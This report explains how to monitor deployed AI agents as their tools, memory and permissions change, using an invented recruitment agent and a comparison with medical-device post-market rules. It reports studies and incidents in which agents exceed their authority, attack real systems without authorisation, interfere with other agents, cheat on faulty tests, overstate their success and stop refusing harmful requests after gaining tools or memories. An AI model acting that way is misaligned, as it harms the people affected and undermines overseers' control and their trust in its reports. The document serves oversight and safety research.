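# Monitoring AI agents after deployment when their tools, memory and permissions change

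## What changes when an AI agent gets new tools, memory or permissions?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with software tools, with limited human involvement in each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applicants. Monitoring an agent after deployment means collecting and reviewing data on what it does in real work. Manufacturers have long monitored physical products in a similar way, but agents are harder to monitor because people can connect new tools, turn on memory or remove a requirement for human approval while the underlying language model stays the same. The agent can then do things that nobody tested at the start.

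### How an agent works

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, treats some of its output as requests for action. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the model names an action in a prescribed format, and the harness carries it out within the permissions the user has granted. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describe an agent's work as a repeated cycle of planning, acting and observing.

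Take an agent that handles job applications. A new CV arrives, and the following happens:

1. The harness puts together a long text. It contains standing instructions, a description of every tool on offer, any relevant memories and the task itself.
2. The model reads this text and returns a request, for instance to open the CV in the applicant database.
3. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the query and adds the CV to the end of the text.
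4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, which may now request the job description, or ask to save a draft reply.
5. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer instead of another request.

*Phronix* (2026) explains that a model is stateless, keeping nothing between calls and sampling each answer afresh, so any continuity an agent has comes from the loop around it. A new tool or a stored memory therefore reaches the model as additional text. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents, the opening instructions are assembled from separate blocks, including one for the agent's role, one for memory, one on how to use each tool, and one for rules. Editing any block changes what the model reads on every task, including tasks unrelated to the edit.

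### The parts of a configuration, and who controls them

The configuration of an agent is the full set of model version, instructions, tools, memory and permissions in force at a given moment. Only the model version involves the weights, the numbers that training has set. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, use a slightly different division and write the state of an agent at step $t$ as

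$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $M$ for memory, $T$ for tools and skills, and $W$ for workflow. The notation makes it easy to see that $A_{t+1}$ can differ from $A_t$ while $\Theta$ stays constant. For monitoring, it helps to list instructions and permissions separately, since different people control them.

| Part | What can change while the weights stay fixed | Who typically controls it |
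|---|---|---|
| Model version | Nothing; a new version usually means new weights | The model developer makes it; the agent provider selects it |
| Instructions | Someone adds, removes or rewords a rule | The agent provider, often with additions from the deployer |
| Tools | Someone connects a new tool; a supplier rewrites a tool or its description | The provider or deployer connects it; the tool supplier maintains it |
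| Memory | Entries accumulate, go out of date or disappear | The provider designs the store; the agent writes to it from what users do |
| Permissions | Read access becomes write access; an approval step disappears | The deployer, within the limits and defaults that the provider sets |

The provider here is the company that builds the agent and offers it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Both words also have a legal meaning, which matters later. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds separate roles for platform companies and end users, and notes that one organisation can fill several roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff, for example, is both provider and deployer. More often the roles fall to different firms. Reid and colleagues observe that companies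 can now buy agents without having any technical expertise, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

An instruction such as "Do not email candidates" is text that the model reads and usually follows. A permission is enforced in software, so if the agent has no right to use the email tool, the harness blocks the request whatever the model produces. IMDA advises organisations to prefer permissions over instructions for limiting riskier actions. Monitoring should treat changes to the two differently, because deleting a permission check removes a hard barrier, while rewording an instruction shifts the model's tendencies by an amount that is unknown until someone runs the agent.

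### Planned changes, third-party changes and changes the agent makes itself

Providers and deployers plan some changes, so they know the date and could in principle test the new configuration first. Adding a tool is the typical example. Another is removing human approval, which happened on a large scale in Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic. Until the summer of 2026, the agent by default asked its user before many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on several subscription plans would instead send each action to an automated check, which blocks those it classes as dangerous. Users who had set their own default kept it, administrators could set one for their whole organisation, and enterprise customers got time to review the change.

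Replacing human approval with an automated check does not always make an agent more dangerous. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding task and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. Still, an approval step may do little in practice. Its use can also decline without any announced change. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users of Claude Code let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

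Third parties can also change an agent's tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard under which a supplier runs a "server" that offers tools and describes them to any agent that connects. The supplier can rewrite a tool or its description at any time. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. When an agent asks GitHub's server to create a project and gives only a name, version 1.3 of the server makes the project public, while version 1.4 makes it private. If the supplier goes back to version 1.3 for an unrelated reason, the same request will create public projects again. The paper also shows that releases can treat the same request differently even when the relevant descriptions match, so comparing descriptions is not enough to catch every change.

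An update to a tool can also widen what an agent has the authority to do even when programmers would call it compatible, meaning that every request that worked before still works. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines such updates, for example those that let a tool accept an additional argument. Its pilot compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 packages. The core cases came from six servers, which suggests that the problem is concentrated.

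Ordinary changes to tools are much more common than dangerous ones. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed tools from the first to the latest versions of their servers and found that suppliers had modified 32.5% of them and deprecated another 22.1%. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertise, two in five silently. The registry that lists the servers does not keep versions of the tool definitions, so a deployer cannot look up a tool's earlier description there. A commercial email service may well change less than the average server in the census, but a deployer would have to check.

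The remaining kind of change happens when the agent writes to its own memory. Nobody schedules these edits, and usually nobody reviews them one by one. For example, Computer Weekly reported that when a recruiter using LinkedIn's hiring agent prefers a certain level of experience, that preference should persist in later searches and sessions. LinkedIn keeps versions of the agent's instructions and can restore earlier ones.

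A preference need not be something the recruiter ever said. Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure Inference as Memory*, a paper by LinkedIn researchers, built a simulation in which an assistant works out from recruiters' behaviour how much they care about location, skills, seniority, workplace type and visa sponsorship. If a recruiter first archives candidates whose only fault is that they live in the wrong place, and later accepts some, the assistant may infer that location has become negotiable. These inferences can be wrong, and Bodigutla and colleagues warn that a wrong one may persist and influence later sessions. In a hard test that required linking events across several hiring projects, one version of the system correctly identified which preference a recruiter had relaxed in 60% of cases. (The test was small, with 20 cases for each version, half of them without enough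 evidence for an answer.)

Even a correct memory can cause trouble. Chen and colleagues stress that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its original context justifies. Suppose a recruiter remarks that one post cannot wait for a visa application. The remark is accurate for that post, but if the agent treated it as a general rule about the recruiter, it would count against foreign applicants for every later post.

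### The recruitment agent over 90 days

From here on, this report uses an invented example. An employer buys a recruitment agent from a software company, the provider, which built it on another firm's language model. The model does not change during the three months the example covers. The agent's duties are realistic. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews and drafting rejection emails among the usual actions of recruitment agents.

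| Date | Change | What the agent can do that it could not do before |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Release | Read CVs, compare them with the job description, draft replies and suggest a decision. A recruiter sends every message and takes every decision. |
| Day 30 | The employer connects a tool that sends email | Write to candidates directly, for instance to acknowledge an application, ask for a missing document or offer an interview. Rejections still wait for a recruiter's approval. |
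| Day 60 | The provider adds a memory of recruiters' preferences, and the employer turns it on | Carry information from one session to the next, infer what a recruiter wants, and treat the same CV differently for different recruiters. |
| Day 90 | The employer lets the agent reject candidates without approval | Close an application and send a rejection that no person has read. |

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what it can do with its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can decide its own course without a human. The Day 30 change mainly enlarges the action-space. A recruiter can fix a mistake in a draft in a minute, but nobody can recall an email from a candidate's inbox, and IMDA uses messages to outsiders as its example of an action that is hard to reverse. The Day 90 change raises autonomy without adding a tool, and somebody might make it by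 unticking a single box in the settings.

The change on day 60 doesn't fit well under either heading. The agent has the same tools and approval rules as on day 59, but what the model reads before it assesses a CV now depends on which recruiter opened the session and what that recruiter did the previous week. Before day 60, one description of the agent covered every user. Now there are in effect as many configurations as recruiters, and they grow more different as entries accumulate.

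The changes also combine. Suppose the agent's memory wrongly records that a recruiter dislikes career breaks. Between day 60 and day 90, this leads to a poor suggestion that the recruiter can overrule. After day 90, the same entry can lead the agent to turn a candidate away. Real vendors have reason to be careful at this point, and X0PA, a recruitment software company whose practice IMDA describes, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. The employer in the example loses a great deal of oversight on day 90 if its recruiters had been reading each case, but less than the settings suggest if they had been approving cases without reading them.

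The table shows only the planned changes. The email supplier might publish a new release on day 45, and from day 60 the memory can be different every evening. An employer that carefully recorded its own three decisions would still not know the configuration on day 75.

### Drift, baseline and random variation

If the agent gets the same CV several times on day 0, in the same configuration, its wording will differ each time. It may suggest an interview in most runs and ask for more information in one or two. This variation is random because the model samples its output afresh on every call, so it is not evidence that the agent has changed.

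A baseline is a record of how the agent behaved in a configuration that someone has assessed, kept for comparison with its later behaviour. A useful baseline includes several runs per CV, because a single run would not show how much the agent's answers vary when nothing about it has changed.

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts on comparable tasks, beyond its ordinary random variation. A single odd rejection is not drift, because it doesn't last. If the employer advertises a more senior post and the agent turns down more applicants, the tasks are no longer comparable, and the agent may be assessing CVs just as it did before. A small rise in suggested rejections could also be the same random variation that was present on day 0.

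A change in configuration does not always cause drift. The employer can connect the email tool and find that the agent still assesses CVs exactly as it did before. Only experiments can show how often behaviour does change. Drift can also be desirable, as when a memory leads to the better shortlists the employer wanted. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent can find ways to combine its existing tools that its provider did not anticipate, so its behaviour may shift even when nobody has added anything. They also argue that the provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation unless it keeps versions of the tools, memory and rules in force, so that it can run the same tasks again.

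Some new behaviour has no baseline. The recruitment agent could not send email on day 0, so the employer has no earlier record of whom the agent writes to, how often, or what it discloses. On day 31 the employer can compare the agent's CV assessments with the old ones, but has to start a new record for the emails.

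## How far does an agent's behaviour change as a result?

Once the employer connects the email tool, the recruitment agent will do things it never did before, and it may also judge CVs differently. A configuration change can widen an agent's reach, so that the same inclinations lead to more actions or more serious ones. Separately, it can alter the agent's disposition, meaning the choices it tends to make on tasks it could already do.

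Let $p_C(a \mid x)$ be the probability that an agent in configuration $C$ requests action $a$ on task $x$, and let $R_C$ be the set of actions the harness will carry out on request. Moving from $C$ to $C'$ widens the agent's reach if $R_{C'}$ contains actions that $R_C$ lacks. It alters the agent's disposition if $p_{C'}(a \mid x)$ differs from $p_C(a \mid x)$ on tasks where the new actions don't help. Without that condition, every new tool would count as altering disposition, since any use of it replaces some other action. The weights don't appear in either definition, so an agent's disposition can change while its model stays identical.

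Research on how agents change over time is scarce. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by main concern. They counted 14 on validity over time, compared with 105 on behaviour in general. Most of the experiments below therefore compare two configurations, and very few follow one agent for long.

### Tools

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images, such as a picture of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. They tested each model without tools and then with four tools for labelling what is in an image, zooming, reading printed text and running code. On average, the models failed to refuse 32% of the requests without tools and 38% with them. The rate rose for every model on each of the three benchmarks.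 Each model's average rise ranged from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

A tool for zooming in on photographs is no help in picking pockets, and the answer is text in both conditions, so wider reach cannot explain much of this. Takehi and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original image, the failure rate stayed at about 34%, so what the tool returned hardly mattered. Rewording the prompt for five commercial models changed the rate by at most half a percentage point, while tools changed it by about four.

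The researchers propose two explanations, which could both be true: tool output piles up and buries the original request, or the model focuses on describing what the tools returned and attends less to safety. Two results support the first. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool calls and rose with each call. When the researchers repeated the request just before the final answer, failures fell by 7.6%.

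Other work suggests that search tools have a similar effect. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared models with and without access to outside information and reports that access reduced refusals on all four of its benchmarks, occasionally to the level of "uncensored" models. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) examined web retrieval and found that the harmful content in the answers came from the model, not from the retrieved page.

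So an email tool could affect how the employer's agent handles CVs, even though the two jobs look unrelated. The size of the effect is unknown, because ranking applicants is very different from refusing to explain pickpocketing. If the burying explanation is right, a tool that the agent rarely calls should have less effect than one it calls on every case.

Agents can also write and keep their own tools. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to write a reusable tool, and the second was similar but security-sensitive. On average, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. This high rate is not evidence that behaviour changed, because the study did not test agents on the second task without a stored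 tool, and those agents might have written equally weak code on the spot.

The same researchers offered agents software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. The best model refused 7% of the 371 samples. When the researchers added an instruction to assess the project's safety first, that model refused 69%. This short instruction changed behaviour much more than access to tools did in the experiment with images.

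### Memory

The evidence on memory is more dramatic and includes rates from before and after. Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent that improves itself through experience goes wrong in the process. In one test, a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those notes in view. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the notes and 54.4% with them, while the share of requests for which it produced successful harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, and nobody had put anything harmful into the notes.

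A second test used 40 short histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new query. The histories made a shortcut look successful. For example, customers who were given refunds then left good ratings. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the histories, but when shown them, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases.

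The researchers wrote these histories by hand to contain a misleading pattern, and it is unclear how often real work would produce one. They also compared a full memory only with an empty one. A third condition, with harmless notes of the same length, would have shown how much of the effect came from the content and how much from the added length.

In another simulation, however, the pattern arose without anyone deliberately introducing it. Shao and colleagues ran a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those tests, the logs recorded that it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. An employer that tested its agent once a quarter would probably miss when such a change happened, and an average over the quarter would obscure the timing.

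The recruitment agent could pick up a similar shortcut. Recruiters in a hurry approve suggested rejections quickly and argue about suggested interviews, so a memory of which suggestions were approved without dispute would push the agent towards recommending rejection, even though nobody had asked for that.

Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, helped only partly. In the shortcut test, it lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The programming agent's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate. Deleting the memory should work better in principle, as long as nothing else has absorbed its contents. But in a survey of self-evolving agents that covered 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether everything derived from a bad memory can be repaired, or on what happens when the agent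 resumes learning afterwards.

### Permissions

There seems to be no published experiment that changes only an agent's permissions and measures what the agent then chooses to do. This gap is serious because an approval step is easy to remove.

If a permission exists only in the harness and nothing in the text mentions it, the model receives the same input before and after the change. The probabilities for its first request are therefore the same, and only the agent's reach has widened. Its disposition can shift later in the task, because a request that goes through adds different text to the model's input than one that a person blocks. Disposition can also shift immediately if the harness includes the current approval rules in that input, as many do in some form.

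The range of outcomes an agent can bring about is easier to measure, and the name of a setting is a poor guide to it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and works out which of them three programming agents could bring about in 13 settings. In its two approval modes, OpenAI's Codex could bring about 597 of the 599, but only 53% of outcomes without a person or a second model agreeing. With "Full Access", it could bring about all 599 alone. OpenCode, another of the agents, could bring about the same 537 outcomes in its normal mode and in a planning mode that restricts file editing, because it could still change files by typing commands. These figures don't show how often agents do any of these things.

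How often agents exceed their intended authority depends heavily on the model and the circumstances. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that this happened in 19.2% of assigned tasks overall, and that changing the harness could shift the rate for the same model. Agents seem to do it more often after a failure. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), most of the eleven models sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough. GPT-5.2 did so 5 times initially, 13 times after one failure and 35 times after two.

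Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, held permissions constant and varied what the agent read. Two copies of a model each prepared a software release on a shared system. Each agent's written assignment covered its own release, but its permissions also covered the other's. Kanchi varied whether the agent's list of options mentioned interfering with the other release, whether the text stated what interfering would achieve, and whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52 for each model and condition, in which an agent interfered.

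| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference not listed (all four combinations of the other factors) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed; independent reward; consequence not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed; independent reward; consequence stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed; competitive reward; consequence not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed; competitive reward; consequence stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

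The tool for interfering was available in every row. So an agent can leave a permission unused for a long time, then start using it when somebody rewrites a menu, which nobody would record as a change in permissions. Newer models may be less prone to this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 declined to interfere in all 100 of their episodes.

In a second environment, where two agents handled security incidents, Kanchi added software that blocked any action outside an agent's assignment. The number of deadlines the other agent needlessly missed fell from 14 or 15 in 40 episodes to at most one. This is close to an experiment on permissions, but it measures damage, so we can't tell from it whether the agents became any less inclined to interfere. They could still delay each other by exaggerating the urgency of their own incident, which was within their assignment.

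The remaining studies of permissions examine the people who approve requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three approval rules, but all participants supervised the same scripted actions, so the agent could not react to the rule in force. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people who saw a conventional approval prompt accepted 66 of 120 unsafe requests. With a display designed to highlight the consequences, they accepted 29 but also rejected a few more legitimate requests.

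The effect at day 90 can be roughly estimated from these numbers. Suppose the recruitment agent wrongly suggests rejecting 20 candidates a month. If recruiters catch 45% of the mistakes, as people did with the conventional prompt, 11 candidates a month are wrongly rejected before day 90 and 20 a month afterwards. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the number rises from about 17 a month to 20. The harm therefore increases by between about a sixth and four fifths, even though the agent's disposition stays the same. Both catch rates come from other kinds of work, so the employer would need to measure its own to know how many wrongful rejections the approval step prevents.

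### The setting

An agent's behaviour can also change when its surroundings change but its tools, memory and permissions stay the same. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added up to four everyday hazards to each of 618 office and personal tasks: a message from someone other than the user asking for a change, an instruction planted in a record, a reason to alter an app that the task did not involve, and an error that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. The user's instruction and the correct result stayed the same. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% with all the hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. The share of runs in which the agent overstated its success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%.

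This is not drift, since the tasks with hazards are harder and the hazards may have exposed existing weaknesses. But a new tool often puts an agent in a new setting. Before day 30, candidates reach the agent only through their CVs. Afterwards it asks them for documents, and if it also reads the replies, some people will ask it for things the recruiter has not approved. Such requests from someone other than the user did the most damage in Lia and Dipta's experiment.

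An agent's behaviour can also change when it sees what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. They were instructed not to special-case the test and to report the problem if they could not finish honestly. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

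The agents in those live teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 96% of runs instead of 44%, GPT-4.1 in 86% instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Since the weights, tools, permissions and rule stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the dispositions of the models that did cheat had changed. Part of the effect may have come from the record showing a working method, but labelling the cheat as accepted also mattered. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

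It is less clear how long the habit lasts. In one test, agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. The cheating rate was 70% among those that Vaid had earlier shown an accepted cheat, and 32% among those whose first record had been empty too. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The change in behaviour appears to depend mostly on the text in front of the model and to fade when that text is removed, and an agent with a long memory keeps more of that text.

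Catching a cheat did not stop it from influencing agents that saw it. When Vaid had a second model review submissions, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. A monitoring team that flags a bad action but leaves it where the agent can read it may fail to stop it influencing what the agent does next.

### Project Vend

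Outside the laboratory, several parts of a configuration usually change together. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), for example, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave the agent a customer database, better information about what it had paid for its stock, a web browser and a way to collect payment in advance. They also put a second agent in charge of it as "CEO". Weeks with a negative profit margin then largely disappeared.

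The shop's results cannot confidently be attributed to the tools and the supervisor alone, because other things changed too. The model went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, new instructions made the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered, and staff grew tired of haggling. After the CEO agent was added, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so monitoring discounts alone would have made the change look like a great success. The CEO agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of it.

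The shop then went to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic had invited reporters to try to break it. They tested the setups from both phases. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the shop lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The agent may have been as eager to please as before, with the reporters pushing harder than earlier customers. The loss therefore doesn't show that the new tools made the agent worse, or that they failed to improve it. Testing either claim would have required running the old and new configurations in the same newsroom, with the same reporters, and comparing the losses.

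### The Anthropic incidents of 2026

Here the agents' actual access differed from what everyone assumed. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September the company added a fourth incident, dating from January, and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four incidents comprise seven runs by four models. In each, the instructions described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

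The models attacked a target, as the exercise asked, and an open connection turned the simulated attack into a real one. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which is much the same as saying that only the models' reach had changed. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks that the models read the evidence in a biased way, favouring whatever let them carry on, and pursued the task recklessly. On this view, the open connection exposed an existing disposition that testing before release had missed.

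The revised view rests partly on reruns, in which Anthropic's researchers edited the text the model saw and restarted a recorded run from a chosen point. Hints that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge this, but it acted much as before. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet. Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to the edits, and attacked much less often when they suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% if three of the model's own turns came in between. As with the buried requests in the image experiment, an instruction had less effect as more text followed it.

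These reruns are the closest thing to a control in any of the field cases. Anthropic points out a weakness in them, that each begins partway through a run with the model's earlier misbehaviour still in view. They also vary only what the model believed about its access, not the access itself. Anthropic had already cautioned in July, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, that the incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Matching runs of the same exercises with the connection closed would have shown whether closing it changed the models' behaviour.

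A separate incident makes it less likely that the false instructions were the only cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

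## What must manufacturers of physical products monitor after sale?

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how its models would behave once a simulated attack became a real one. Tests of medicines, implants and cars have long had the same limit, so the law in the EU, the US and many other places requires manufacturers to keep collecting data while people use the product. This duty is called post-market monitoring, or post-market surveillance in the medical device rules. Market surveillance, by contrast, is the checking that authorities do themselves.

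### Why testing before sale is not enough

Tests before sale involve few people. Suppose a device injures one patient in 10,000 and the manufacturer tries it on 3,000. The probability that the trial shows no injury at all is

$$(1-p)^n = (1-0.0001)^{3000} \approx 0.74,$$

so about three such trials in four would find nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury, the manufacturer would need roughly $3/p$ patients, or 30,000, and a single injury would hardly prove that the device had caused it.

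Trials are also short and take place under unusually good conditions. Researchers often exclude patients with several illnesses, and experienced surgeons do the operations. The artificial joint manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010, after a registry of joint operations in England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. A trial lasting one or two years could not have measured the five-year rate.

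### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), contains some of the most detailed duties of this kind. It covers sticking plasters, pacemakers and any software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. It sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For devices above class I, an independent testing organisation called a notified body takes part in the conformity assessment, the check before sale.

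An infusion pump, for example, feeds a drug into a patient's vein and typically belongs to class IIb. Its manufacturer first writes a monitoring plan that names the data sources, the methods for investigating complaints, and the thresholds at which the manufacturer will reconsider whether the pump's benefits still outweigh its risks. The sources include incident reports, feedback from users and distributors, scientific literature, patient registries and public information about similar devices. The manufacturer normally also has to plan a clinical follow-up, such as a study of patients who use the pump, or justify leaving it out.

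The regulation requires manufacturers to gather these data "actively and systematically" for as long as the device is in use, with an effort that matches its risk. *System and plan*, by the Finnish medicines regulator Fimea, explains that handling incident reports and customer feedback is only the reactive part, and that manufacturers must also seek out information, including on competitors' products. It was apparently not obvious how to organise this. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the Commission and national authorities sit, published guidance on the system and the plan in December 2025, more than four years after the regulation took effect (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*).

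Manufacturers also write periodic reports, which summarise the data and the conclusions on benefit and risk, and give the number of devices sold and, where practicable, how often people use them. Manufacturers of class IIb and III devices update the report at least once a year, and those of class IIa devices at least every two years. A notified body reviews each report for class III devices and implants. Manufacturers of class I devices write a simpler report instead, update it when necessary and show it to the authority on request.

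If something goes badly wrong, the manufacturer can't wait for the next periodic report. A serious incident is one that led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer has to tell the national authority immediately, and at the latest within:

- 2 days for a serious public health threat;
- 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health;
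- 15 days for other serious incidents, including near misses.

These limits run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident or threat, even if it does not yet know the cause. A reasonable possibility that the pump was responsible is enough for a report. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, and can send an incomplete report first.

The manufacturer then investigates. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the pump in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. If the pumps already in hospitals need a repair, a software update or a recall, the manufacturer reports this too and sends users a notice that explains the fault "without understating the level of risk". It also uses what it learns to update the risk assessment, the design and the instructions for use.

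All these reports are supposed to go into one EU database, Eudamed, for the Commission and the member states to look for patterns that no single country would notice. The rollout has been slow. *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, from the Irish regulator HPRA, lists four parts of the database that became mandatory on 28 May 2026, and incident reporting is not among them. BSI, a certification company, had written that the Commission expected to declare the incident-reporting part functional in the third quarter of 2026.

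### Reporting a rise in minor events

Some events are too minor or too familiar to report one at a time. A false alarm on an infusion pump harms nobody, but nurses may start to ignore a pump that gives many. Manufacturers therefore have to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of such events if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable risks. In a question-and-answer document on trend reporting, MDCG interprets this as requiring manufacturers to systematically review all incidents and expected side effects that are not serious incidents.

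Suppose the manufacturer expects two false alarms per 1,000 treatments, and hospitals carry out 10,000 treatments a quarter. It should then see about 20 false alarms. One quarter it counts 32. If alarms occur independently at the expected rate, their number $X$ follows a Poisson distribution, and

$$P(X \ge 32) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{31} \frac{e^{-20}\,20^k}{k!} \approx 0.008.$$

Chance alone would produce a count this high in fewer than 1 in 100 quarters, so the manufacturer should look for a cause. A count of 25 would be weak evidence of a problem, because chance produces at least that many in about 1 in 6 quarters.

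The calculation is possible only because the manufacturer wrote down the expected frequency in advance. Its monitoring plan must also specify the observation period and the statistical method. This is the closest device law comes to requiring a baseline like the one the recruitment agent needs. Similarly, the agent's provider could record how often recruiters overrule the agent's suggestions on day 0 and investigate if the rate rises.

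The manufacturer chooses its own method, so a high threshold or a badly chosen period can hide a real increase. The count also depends on hospitals reporting false alarms. If they report a constant share $r$ of $N$ false alarms, the manufacturer counts $rN$, which doubles when $N$ doubles. But if nurses get tired of filling in forms and $r$ halves in the quarter when $N$ doubles, the count stays the same.

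### Other products, and the rules in the US

The table compares EU and US rules on devices, US rules on vehicles, and general consumer-product law in both places. The FDA is the US agency that regulates medicines and devices, and the CPSC is the US agency that regulates most consumer goods.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | What data must be sought actively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
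| EU medical devices | Manufacturer | A serious incident, a corrective action in the field, or a significant rise in minor events | 2, 10 or 15 days for incidents; periodic reports above class I | User feedback, literature, registries, data on similar devices and usually clinical follow-up |
| US medical devices, general reporting | Manufacturers and importers; hospitals and nursing homes | A death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days in urgent cases; 10 working days for hospitals | Little beyond investigating complaints and running a feedback process |
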